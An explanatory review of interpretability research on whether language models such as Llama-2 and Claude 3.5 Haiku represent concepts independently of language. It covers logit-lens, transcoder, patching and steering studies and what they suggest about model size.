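# Language-independent concepts in language models and whether they grow with model size

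## What does it mean for a model to represent a concept independently of language?

Large language models read and write dozens of languages, even though English usually makes up most of their training text. A model that can name the opposite of "small" can usually do the same for the French "petit" and the Chinese "小". Researchers have found parts of such models' internal activity that respond to smallness in all three languages. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more of this activity between languages than a smaller model does. This suggests that models represent concepts more abstractly as they grow. The strength of that evidence depends on what exactly the languages share and on what "larger" means.

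### From a French prompt to a French word

Suppose a prompt asks, in French, for the opposite of "petit" and stops just after an opening quotation mark. The correct continuation is "grand". A tokeniser first splits the prompt into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Claude 3.5 Haiku's tokeniser splits even "contraire", French for "opposite", into several tokens. The model then looks up a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, for each token, and from then on it computes only with vectors.

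Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, set out these computations for Llama-2, a family of models whose weights Meta has published. The smallest Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 32 layers, and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The vector that the model holds for one token position after a given layer is the *hidden state*. Each layer adds something to the hidden state that it receives:

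$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{(j)}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $j$. The layer's computation $f_j$ can use only position $i$ and the positions before it. It consists of attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, followed by a feed-forward network (often called an "MLP"), which transforms each position separately.

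The model predicts the next token from the hidden state at the last position, which in this prompt holds only a quotation mark. Information from earlier positions must therefore reach it, including that the prompt asks for an opposite, that the word in question means small, and that the answer should be in French. After the last layer, the model multiplies this hidden state by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and "grand" (or its first fragment) should have the highest probability. Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so researchers can also apply this final step to a middle layer to see which words that layer is closest to, a method called the logit lens.

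### Features, and how researchers extract them

No one can tell by looking at a list of 4,096 numbers whether it represents the concept of smallness. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions or learned units in a model's internal activity that respond to an identifiable property of the text. Lindsey and colleagues concede that this notion "remains fuzzy".

Researchers disagree about whether a concept can be identified with a single neuron, one of the small units inside a feed-forward network. Anthropic (2023) argued against this because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in the image model Inception v1, for example, responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each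 concept across many of them. Several papers challenged this view in late 2026. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Neurons may therefore be good enough units for studying concepts. But Cammarata's percentage depends partly on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one concept or two, which is the question that studies of multilingual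 models are trying to answer.

A *sparse autoencoder* learns its own units instead of using the model's neurons. It is a separate network that researchers train on the model's hidden states. Its encoder turns a hidden state into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder holds one fixed direction for each feature and approximates the original hidden state by adding up the directions of the active features, weighted by their activations. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and activity, so the autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features but needs only a few to rebuild any one hidden state. A researcher then reads the passages on which a feature is most active and labels it. A label such as "smallness" is therefore a person's (or another model's) judgement about a set of examples, and it can be wrong.

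A dictionary of this kind describes a hidden state but not the computation that produced it. In 2024 Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored a remedy, the transcoder, which takes the input of a feed-forward layer and approximates its output through a wider set of sparse features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extend this to the *cross-layer transcoder*, whose features read the hidden state at one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones:

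$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the hidden state going into layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ are the feature activations, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the transcoder's approximation of the feed-forward network's output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. The approximation is far from perfect. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the feed-forward networks of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts, a set that excluded the easiest cases. Even when the outputs match, the transcoder may reach them through different steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with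 known internal steps, that the pressure towards sparsity can lead the transcoder to replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts.

With features in hand, independence from language becomes something to measure. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, took 600,000 short passages, balanced across English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and noted in which passages each feature was active. If $p_l(f)$ is the share of feature $f$'s active passages that are in language $l$, the score is the entropy

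$$H(f) = -\sum_{l} p_l(f) \log p_l(f)$$

which they rescale to run from 0 to 1. A feature that fires in one language only scores 0, and a feature that fires equally often in all five scores 1. Language-specific and language-independent features are thus the two ends of a scale. A high score does not make a feature conceptual, since one that responds to digits would also do well.

### Separate copies, English in the middle, or one shared concept

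A model might handle "small", "petit" and "小" with separate mechanisms for each language. Its middle layers would then contain separate English, French and Chinese features for smallness, and no feature that fires on all three words. Hidden states would group more by language than by meaning, and damaging the French mechanisms would not affect the model's answers in Chinese. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, consider a related possibility, in which a concept is always entangled with its language and the model translates with a different mapping for each pair of languages.

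Under the *English pivot* hypothesis, a model asked in French for the opposite of "petit" converts the word to the English "small", finds the English "big", and translates that into "grand" near the end. Wendler and colleagues quote a press article that describes a machine as thinking in English and translating into Estonian at the last moment, and they report that many researchers assume something similar. The hypothesis predicts that, on a French prompt, the middle layers represent English words and other features specific to English text. It also predicts that disrupting English-specific features would spoil the French answer. With an English prompt, the model would skip both translation steps.

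The remaining candidate is one shared concept of smallness that isn't specific to any language. Early layers would map each language's words onto it, middle layers would compute its opposite, and late layers would add the output language. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis (2024)* applies a neuroscience model of the human brain to language models. In the brain model, a central hub for meaning integrates information from "spokes", regions that each process one modality, such as vision or hearing. In the language model version, different languages, images and audio all feed into one shared space. If this is right, the same middle-layer features should fire on all three prompts, and information about the output language should be represented separately. Dumas and colleagues suggest a simple form of this separation, in which the hidden state for concept $C$ in language $\ell$ could be a sum, $z_{C^\ell}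 = z_C + z_\ell$, whose two parts lie in perpendicular subspaces. One could then replace $z_\ell$ without changing $z_C$.

Both the English pivot and the shared concept predict that translations have similar representations in the middle layers. Overlap is therefore evidence against separate copies, but it cannot by itself distinguish between the other two. An asymmetry can, if English plays a role on French prompts that French does not play on English ones. Even then, the answer may be a mixture. Wendler and colleagues propose an abstract "concept space" that lies closer to English than to other languages. The answer may also depend on the kind of word. In the models that Harrasse and colleagues trained, the mechanisms for determiners (words such as "the" and "a") stayed largely specific to each language.

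### Four claims of rising strength

The phrase "shared representation" can refer to findings of very different strength. The weakest is that translations have *similar hidden states*, meaning that the vector for a French sentence is closer to the vector for its English translation than to the vectors for other English sentences. The two vectors must encode something the sentences have in common, but it might be only the topic or a few proper names, and the model might not use it.

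There is stronger evidence for a language-independent concept if the same features fire on a text and its translation. Researchers can measure this overlap, for instance, as intersection over union, the number of features active in both texts divided by the number active in either. They can also look up what the shared features respond to. The result depends on the feature dictionary. Harrasse and colleagues trained their transcoders on equal amounts of each language because unbalanced data would bias the features towards the dominant one. A feature can also fire without influencing the model's answer.

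Whether *the same circuit* produces the answer in each language depends on which features influence the output. Researchers usually study this with an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues examined 27 features that they had grouped as multilingual in the three "opposite of small" prompts. Twenty were active in all three languages, but only ten appeared in all three graphs after the researchers pruned the parts with little influence. Some of that gap may be due to the pruning threshold. Still, counting active features would have made the three computations look more alike than the graphs do.

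The strongest claim is that swapping the shared part between languages changes the output as predicted. The basic technique, activation patching, copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. In the notation above, one sets $h_i^{(j)}(T) = h_{i'}^{(j)}(S)$, where $S$ is the source prompt and $T$ the target prompt, and lets the run on $T$ continue. Suppose a researcher replaces the features for "petit" in the French prompt with the features for "hot" from an English prompt. If the concept is shared, the model should now answer "froid", the French for "cold". There would be no reason to expect this if each language had its own copy of the concept, because the French part of the model could not use the English features. Lindsey and colleagues made this swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the model produced an opposite of "hot" in the language of each prompt.

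Dumas and colleagues insist on such experiments because similarity scores, the logit lens, and classifiers that read a property off hidden states are all observational. Swaps also have weaknesses, since they cover only the words tried, and a large enough change to a hidden state may force an output that the model would not normally produce. The four claims are not strictly cumulative either, since Dumas and colleagues swap whole hidden states without extracting any features or drawing any circuit.

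### What "larger" can mean

The clearest sense of a larger model is one with more parameters than others in the same family. Llama-2, for example, comes with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters, and about 90% of its training corpus is English. Comparing these models holds much else constant but doesn't isolate the parameter count, because they also have different numbers of layers (32, 40 and 80) and different vector lengths (4,096, 5,120 and 8,192). Depth could matter by itself. In 12-layer models of about 178 million parameters, Harrasse and colleagues found the expected pattern of language-specific features in the early and late layers and shared features in the middle. In a 4-layer model of about 68 million parameters, all layers scored about the same. They attributed this to depth, but the 4-layer model was also trained on simple stories, while the 12-layer models were trained on web text.

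A model's features may also become more shared across languages as it trains on more text, even if its size stays fixed. Researchers can study this by comparing saved copies of one model from different points in its training.

People also call a model larger when they mean it is from a newer generation. Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B, both tested by Dumas and colleagues, have nearly the same number of parameters but come from different generations and have different training data. A difference between their results would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of size. Commercial models are even harder to compare because companies often publish neither the parameter counts nor the details of the training data, so an outsider cannot tell whether size, training data or both changed.

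### What studies of multilingual encoders had found by 2020

Researchers were studying shared spaces before today's chatbots, in models such as multilingual BERT (mBERT), an encoder that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. Google trained mBERT on Wikipedia in 104 languages, without marking which sentences were translations of each other. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) took 5,000 pairs of English and German sentences and shifted each English vector by the average difference between the two languages. The nearest German vector was the correct translation more than half the time in all but the lowest layers, though accuracy declined in the last few. The sharing was uneven across languages. After training on labelled Urdu, mBERT identified parts of speech in Hindi with 91% accuracy, although the two languages use different scripts.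 After training on English, its accuracy in Japanese was 49%.

Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, judged mBERT only moderately language-neutral. A simple classifier could identify the language of a sentence from its averaged hidden states 96% of the time, and 85% of the time after they subtracted each language's mean vector. Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *It's not Greek to mBERT*, tried to split each vector into the sum of a language part and a meaning part. When they changed only the language part, the model's top guess was the correct translation of an English word 10.5% of the time, against 3.6% for a simple nearest-word baseline. When they instead gave mBERT a fill-in-the-blank sentence asking for the translation, it was right 44.9% of the time. They concluded that such a simple sum cannot capture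 most of what mBERT has learned about word translation.

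## What did the three sizes of Llama-2 show?

Unlike mBERT, the generative models that followed it learned mostly from English text, which raised the question of whether they use English internally even when the prompt and the answer are in other languages. Wendler and colleagues presented what they believed to be the first empirical test of this at the 2024 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, using all three sizes of Llama-2. At every size, the middle layers favoured the English version of the correct answer before the last layers switched to the target language. The study did not measure whether language-independent concepts become more common as models grow.

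### Prompts with one right answer

Llama-2's training data are mostly English. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the models, the corpus is 89.70% English, 0.17% German, 0.16% French, and 0.13% each Chinese and Russian. Meta's classifier could not assign a language to another 8.38%, which includes programming code. The corpus therefore has about 690 times as much English as Chinese. But it contains two trillion tokens, so even 0.13% is 2.6 billion tokens of Chinese, and the models can easily translate simple words into Chinese.

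Wendler and colleagues needed prompts where the next word was obvious and belonged to only one language. A token such as "an" would be useless because it is common in English, French and German. They used three tasks. In the translation task, the prompt gives four words with their translations and then a fifth word without one. The repetition task has the same format, but the model only has to copy the word. In the cloze task, the model sees two solved examples and then fills in the missing word in a short definition, for example one that describes a flower as a common gift that grows in gardens. GPT-4 wrote the definitions in English, and the researchers translated them with DeepL.

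The researchers found 139 Chinese words, mostly nouns, that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. They then translated the words into German, French and Russian, and dropped any translation that began with the same token as the English word, because that token would not reveal the language. The French "photographier", for instance, shares its first token with "photograph". This left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. The selection makes the measurement clean, but it favours short, common words with close equivalents in every language. Words that are harder to translate might behave differently.

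### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

One of the translation prompts ends with `Français: "fleur" - 中文: "`, where "中文" means "Chinese". The correct next token is "花", the Chinese for "flower". At the last position of this prompt, the 7B model computes 32 hidden states, one after each layer. Normally, the model applies the unembedding matrix and the softmax function only to the last of them. The logit lens applies both to the hidden state after any layer $j$, which gives a probability for every token $t$:

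$$P\left(x_{n+1} = t \mid h_n^{(j)}\right) = \frac{\exp\left(u_t \cdot h_n^{(j)}\right)}{\sum_{s} \exp\left(u_s \cdot h_n^{(j)}\right)}$$

Here $n$ is the last position in the prompt, $u_t$ is the row of the matrix for token $t$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is the prediction the model would make if it stopped after layer $j$.

The next step is to go from tokens to languages. If $w_\ell$ is the correct answer in language $\ell$, Wendler and colleagues add up the probabilities of all tokens with which that word could begin:

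$$P\left(\text{lang} = \ell \mid h_n^{(j)}\right) = \sum_{t \in \mathrm{Start}(w_\ell)} P\left(x_{n+1} = t \mid h_n^{(j)}\right)$$

For English "flower", these tokens include "f", "fl", "flow" and "flower". The probabilities for English and Chinese need not add up to one, because other tokens in the vocabulary also receive some.

On the "fleur" prompt, "flower" is the most likely token in the intermediate layers, and "花" overtakes it only at the end. The prompt contains no English, so the model did not copy "flower" from it, and the task did not call for an English word. In the translation tasks, the word in the source language has a probability of zero throughout.

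The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post in which the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist tried it on GPT-2. It works because each layer adds something to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so a given direction tends to keep its meaning from one layer to the next. But a model could perform the same computation while rotating its vectors between layers, and the lens would then return nonsense. The lens can also miss information the model has. In one of the post's examples, GPT-2 has to repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in the text, and the word becomes the top prediction only in the very last layers. The model must have kept some record of the word until then, but not in a form the lens could read.

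Other researchers had already developed a trained version, called the tuned lens, which learns a mapping for each layer that makes the layer's prediction resemble the model's final one. Wendler and colleagues deliberately avoided it because, if a middle layer represented "flower" in English, the mapping would learn to turn it into "花" and hide the English phase.

### English first, then the target language

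When the answer should be in Chinese, word probabilities follow similar curves across the layers in the translation and cloze tasks. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English counterpart has a noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rises sharply and then declines, while the Chinese word's probability grows slowly, overtakes it, and jumps in the last five layers or so.

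The entropy of the whole prediction changes at the same point. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the vocabulary:

$$H = -\sum_{t} P(t) \log_2 P(t)$$

If all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, the entropy would be about 15 bits. In the early layers it is around 14, so the lens shows almost no preference for any token. It falls steeply as the probability of the English word rises. In the 70B model it reaches one to two bits, equivalent to choosing among two to four equally likely tokens. In the middle layers, the lens therefore appears to give fairly high probability to a word that the model will not output.

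Wendler and colleagues also mapped the 70B model's predictions as it translated from German to Chinese, placing hidden states close to the tokens to which the lens gave a high probability. The English and Chinese tokens formed separate clusters, and the path from the first layer to the last went through the English cluster before reaching the Chinese one.

The appendices repeat the tests for German, French and Russian, and for individual pairs of languages. The same sequence appears almost everywhere, at all three sizes. The exception is the task of repeating a Chinese word, where Chinese rises together with English or ahead of it. The researchers suspect tokenisation is the reason. All of their Chinese words are single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones, and a model may rely less on English if it has a dedicated token for the word. Their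 test of Estonian, run only on the 7B model, fits this explanation poorly. Only one of the 99 Estonian words is a single token, yet Estonian also overtakes English in the middle layers on the repetition task. Perhaps the model can copy a word without processing its meaning, but then it is unclear why it does not do so in German, French or Russian.

On the Estonian cloze task, the 7B model never outputs the correct Estonian word, but the lens sometimes finds the correct answer in English in the intermediate layers. In those cases, the model seems to have computed the answer but failed to produce the Estonian word for it.

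The researchers also ran the Chinese tasks on one non-Llama model, Mistral-7B, and obtained consistent results. They take this as a sign that the pattern is universal, but a second model of about the same size is limited evidence for such a broad claim. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) suggests that the training data matter. It tested Llama-2 and BLOOM, a model trained on a more balanced mix of languages, on factual questions in Chinese and identified the language of the ten most likely tokens at each layer. English dominated in the middle-to-upper layers of Llama-2, while the languages were more mixed in BLOOM.

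### How much of the hidden state the lens can read

At face value, these curves support the English pivot, in which the model finds an English answer and translates it at the end. Wendler and colleagues argue for a different interpretation because little of the hidden state affects the lens.

A token's score is the dot product of the hidden state and that token's vector. Any part of the hidden state that is perpendicular to every token vector adds zero to every score, so the lens cannot detect it, but later layers can still use it. In Llama-2 no direction is completely invisible to the lens, because the token vectors span the whole space, but they span it unevenly. In the 70B model, a quarter of the principal components (the directions in which the token vectors vary most) account for half of their variance. A hidden state can therefore point mostly in directions that few tokens use.

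*Token energy* measures how close a hidden state is to the directions that tokens do use. With $v$ for the number of tokens in the vocabulary, its square is

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_{t} \cos^2(h, u_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s,t} \cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular vectors. The numerator is the average squared cosine between the hidden state and all token vectors, and the denominator is the same average among the token vectors themselves. The average of $E^2$ over all tokens is therefore exactly 1. If the hidden state were the vector for "flower", and "flower" were a typical token, its token energy would be about 1.

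In the 70B model, the token energy is only about 0.2 through most of the network, including the layers where the lens returns English words. Since 0.2 squared is 0.04, a typical English token's vector could account for about 4% of the squared length of a hidden state with that value. The other 96% would have to point elsewhere, so most of the hidden state is not an English word.

Such a small part of the vector can make the lens almost certain of "flower" because hidden states in the 70B model are long. Their length is about 90, while token vectors have an average length of 1.52. A token's score is the product of the two lengths and the cosine, or roughly 137 times the cosine. If the cosine for "flower" is 0.1 higher than the cosine for "花", its score is almost 14 points higher, and the softmax gives it several hundred thousand times the probability.

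With entropy, token energy and the language probabilities together, the researchers divide the 70B model's translations into Chinese into three phases:

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Most likely language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

On their account, the first phase combines tokens into words and larger units of meaning, and has little to do with predicting the next token. In the second phase, the hidden state is in an abstract "concept space", where it represents the meaning of the answer, the context, and the language the answer should be in. In the third phase, the model picks a word in that language and discards information that is no longer needed, which would explain why the token energy rises.

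The last row of the table also weakens the argument a little. Even when the model is about to output the correct Chinese word, the token energy is only about 30%. So most of the hidden state is unrelated to any word at the end too, which makes a low value in the middle layers less remarkable.

### Concepts that lean towards English

The lens could return English words even if the middle layers contain concepts that belong to no language. Wendler and colleagues suggest that English tokens lie closer to the concepts they express because the training data contained so much more English. Suppose that the hidden state contains a language-independent direction $c$ for the concept of a flower. The lens compares $c \cdot u_{\text{flower}}$ with $c \cdot u_{\text{花}}$, so it will return "flower" if the English token has the larger component along $c$.

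They illustrate this with a sphere. Token vectors lie on the equator, where left and right stand for English and Chinese, and front and back stand for a concept such as sweetness. The vertical axis holds everything else, including the context. A hidden state starts at the north pole, far from all tokens. It first rotates towards the right degree of sweetness, where the English tokens happen to be nearest, and then moves along the equator to the Chinese word. The researchers conclude that the model's internal common language consists of concepts biased towards English, which would make English a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

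The low token energy rules out the simplest version of the English pivot, in which the middle layers hold an English word and little else. It does not establish that the rest of the hidden state is a shared concept. Some of it could be features that respond only to English text but point away from the vocabulary, which would also keep token energy low. The researchers say they know little about the structure of the concept space. They also did not change any hidden states to see how the output would respond, though Wendler later did this with Dumas and colleagues. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) disputes the idea of a universal concept space because interventions worked better with English text than with other languages.

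A different method gives the three-phase account some independent support. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) examined individual neurons in the same three Llama-2 models. The researchers recorded how often each neuron was active on Wikipedia text in seven languages and calculated the entropy of these frequencies, much as Harrasse and colleagues later did for transcoder features. They classed the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy as language-specific. In the 70B model, the second layer had about 7,000 of these neurons and each of the last four layers had more than 1,000, while layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each. The hidden states for translations of the same text were also most similar in the middle layers. English had 836 language-specific neurons, against roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other languages, as one would expect if English were the default.

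These results suggest revising the account of the first phase. Language-specific neurons become scarce after the first few layers, but the lens produces nothing recognisable until about layer 41. Much of the conversion of the input into a shared form may therefore happen long before the lens can detect any meaning. If so, the "concept space" begins before layer 41, and the lens shows only when the model starts to form its answer.

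### What the comparison of sizes supports

The 70B model has ten times as many parameters as the 7B model and two and a half times as many layers, but the lens still shows English first and the target language in later layers. Meta trained all three models on similarly English-heavy data, so this is reasonable evidence that the English phase isn't limited to small models, at least within this range of sizes.

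Wendler and colleagues did not test whether larger models share more across languages, so their results for the three sizes are not evidence that language-independent concepts grow with model size. They did not extract features, count how many were active in two languages, or compare the hidden states of translations. They also give no figure for how the height or length of the English phase changes with size. Their main geometric analysis covers only the 70B model on the translation task, because the curves had looked consistent across tasks and sizes. The appendices plot token energy for the 7B and 13B models, but Wendler and colleagues comment only that the plots fit the three-phase account.

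A difference between the curves would have been hard to interpret. A lower English peak in the 70B model could mean that its concepts are more abstract, but it could also mean that the model represents more in Chinese. The models also differ in depth. If the final switch to Chinese takes five layers at any size, it takes up about a sixth of the 7B model and a sixteenth of the 70B model. The earlier phases would then fill more of the larger model, even if both models represent concepts in the same way. The lens may also become less reliable with size, since *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) found that it agreed less with trained lenses in larger models.

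Two other studies of Llama-2 reported differences by size, and at first they seem to contradict each other. Peng and Søgaard (2024), in *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*, tested ten models, including Llama-2 models, in six languages. They fitted a linear map from the vectors for concepts in one language to the vectors for the same concepts in another, then checked whether it also worked for new concepts. Larger models showed very good alignment. This is closer to a size trend than anything in the logit-lens study, but it doesn't measure shared features. If a model had separate English and French copies of its concepts, arranged in the same way but in different parts of the space, a linear map could still match them perfectly.

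Tang and colleagues, by contrast, report that neurons in larger models tend to specialise in a single language instead of serving two or more. They mention this in passing while comparing the effects of switching off language-specific neurons in different models. The observation covers only the neurons they had already selected as the most language-specific, so it doesn't establish that larger models share less overall. They selected 1% of the neurons in each model for this comparison, about 3,500 in the 7B model and 23,000 in the 70B model, so it could not show whether the proportion of such neurons rises or falls. Even in the 70B model, many of the selected neurons serve more than one language, since the counts for the seven languages add up to about 34,500. The two findings are also compatible, because a larger model could have more specialised neurons in its first and last layers and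 better-aligned concepts in between.

Results from later model families are also inconclusive. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) found that larger Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models moved towards the language of the prompt. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) compared the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3.1 on four language pairs. On average, the intermediate layers of the two models contained the correct answer about equally often, but the 70B model was consistently better at producing it in the target language. These preliminary results suggest that the extra parameters helped mainly with translating the answer into the target language, which is the step at which the small Llama-2 model failed in Estonian when it already had the answer in English.

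## Do the middle layers work in English, in shared concepts, or does the method mislead?

The logit lens returns English words in Llama-2's middle layers, for which there are three possible explanations. The model may work in English. It may work with language-independent concepts that happen to lie near English words, as Wendler and colleagues argue. Or the lens may make the middle layers look more English than they are. Wendler and colleagues decoded one-word answers, which cannot show which explanation is right. Later researchers decoded longer texts, changed hidden states to see how the output changed, compared models with different training languages, and checked the lens against other methods.

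### English words on the way to French ones

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar let four open models write freely in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. In one example, Llama-3.1-70B continues a French sentence about a boat on a lake. Before the model writes "eau", "lac" and "soleil", the lens returns "water", "lake" and "sun", but it returns no English counterpart for "du" or "le".

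To see how common this is, the researchers had each model generate 720 sentences. GPT-4o then compared each generated word with the English words the lens had returned and scored the best match from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (an exact translation). Words that scored 4 or 5 counted as having passed through English. In Mandarin, 71% of words met this threshold in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages. Nouns and verbs often passed through English, but prepositions and determiners seldom did, at least in Llama and Aya.

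The scoring was generous. One worked example given to GPT-4o accepts "how" as a close synonym of the Dutch "waarop", which means "on which". Still, the difference between kinds of words is informative, because Wendler and colleagues had tested mostly nouns. Whatever role English has in the middle layers, that role is smaller for grammatical words.

### Steering with vectors from different languages

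Schut and colleagues then tested whether these English-leaning states affect what the models write. They used steering, which adds a vector $v$ to the hidden state:

$$h \leftarrow h + \gamma v, \qquad \text{for example } v = h(\text{love}) - h(\text{hate})$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the steering strength. For each of 72 words, the researchers computed one topic vector per language from sentences in that language, and added a second vector to keep the output in the intended language. Steering counted as successful if the model used the word in a sentence without starting to repeat itself. English topic vectors worked best, even when the prompt and output were both in another language. The researchers conclude that the concept space is not universal, because vectors from all languages should work equally well in a universal space.

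This standard seems too strict. A steering vector only estimates a concept, here from about ten sentences, and the English estimate may be cleaner. The models have read more English, and English words split into fewer tokens (1.39 on average for these words in Llama-3.1, against about two in French, German or Dutch). A cleaner estimate of a shared direction would steer better. Much of the direction does seem to be shared. Topic vectors from different languages have a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which means that about 64% of a French vector's squared length lies along its English counterpart. The rest includes something specific to each language.

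The English advantage is also inconsistent. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues steered Llama-3 towards positive or negative sentiment as it continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. Steering with the difference between "Good" and "Bad" worked about as well as using the difference between "Bueno" and "Malo", or their Chinese equivalents.

Another experiment by Schut and colleagues favours shared concepts. They took the hidden states for a question about a country's capital in two languages and blended them in varying proportions. If each state were the sum of a fact and a language, a blend would keep the fact and mix only the languages:

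$$\alpha\, h(\text{hoofdstad van Canada}) + (1-\alpha)\, h(\text{capital of Canada}) = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + \alpha\, h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{English}}$$

The models' accuracy on the blends was generally between their accuracies in the two languages, so blending did not destroy the fact. The models were most likely to answer in English, which also seems to be the default output language in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers conclude that the languages probably share a representation of facts, with a bias towards English.

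### Changing the concept and the language separately

Dumas and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether concepts are separate from languages. They gave Llama-2 7B two prompts, each with five solved translations before the word in question. The source prompt asks for the German word for "book" in Italian, so the answer is "libro". The target prompt asks for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese, so the answer is "柠檬". The researchers copied the hidden state at the last position of the source prompt into the same layer and position of the target run, and let the target run continue. The result depends on the layer at which they made the copy:

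| Layer of the copy | Most likely answer | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | lemon (target) | Chinese (target) |
| 12–16 | limone | lemon (target) | Italian (source) |
| about 17–31 | libro | book (source) | Italian (source) |

Up to layer 11, the last position holds nothing specific to this translation, so replacing its contents has no effect. By layer 12 it holds the output language. The copy then carries over "Italian", but later layers still take "lemon" from earlier in the target prompt, so the model outputs "limone", which is not the correct answer to either prompt. From about layer 17 the last position also holds the concept, so the copy replaces both language and concept. These results are averages over 200 pairs of prompts. The middle stage is less pronounced in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, which suggests that those models compute language and concept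 closer to the same time.

The order of these steps doesn't prove that the concept is language-independent, because the model could hold a specifically German concept of a book and apply a German-to-Italian mapping to it. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the hidden states at the French word for "lemon" with those from the German word for "book", from a chosen layer onwards. The model then gave the Chinese word for "book". But a model with a separate mapping for every pair of languages could also do this, by using its German-to-Chinese mapping.

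To separate the two accounts, Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states for "book" over five source prompts, whose input words were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and inserted the average. If each state is the sum of a shared concept $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell_i}$, then

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\ell_i}$$

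If languages share a concept, averaging its representations across languages should preserve the concept and blur only the language-specific parts. If each language has its own version, the average for "book" would be one-fifth German book, one-fifth Dutch book and so on. The model would not have learned to translate such a mixture, so the probability of the correct Chinese word should fall, but it rose. Averaging over five sets of examples in the same pair of languages gave no such improvement, so the gain came from combining languages. The researchers found the same improvement in five other models, including Llama-2 70B and Aya-23-8B.

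One of the five source words was in Chinese, the language of the answer, so copying may explain part of the gain. In another experiment, which is less open to this objection, the researchers averaged hidden states from Korean, Japanese, Estonian and Finnish prompts and had Llama-2 7B write a definition in French. On a measure of semantic similarity to dictionary definitions, definitions written from such averages scored about the same as or higher than those the model wrote when given the word itself.

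This is strong evidence against separate copies, at least for the simple, picturable words the researchers used. They did not test words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. The result is weaker evidence against the English pivot, because averaging would also work well if the model had turned all five input words into the English "book".

### A space shared with arithmetic, code and images

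Wu and colleagues looked for the same kind of sharing outside natural language. They first compared the hidden states of 5,260 English sentences with those of their Chinese translations. The difference in average similarity between translations and sentences that did not match was largest in the middle layers. They also found that the hidden states for "5+3" are more similar to those for "two plus six" than to those for expressions with a different value. After a comma in a Python list, Llama-2's middle layers give more probability to "and" than to the next item of code. When the image model LLaVA processes a plainly coloured picture, the word nearest to its middle-layer states is the name of the colour up to about a fifth of the time.

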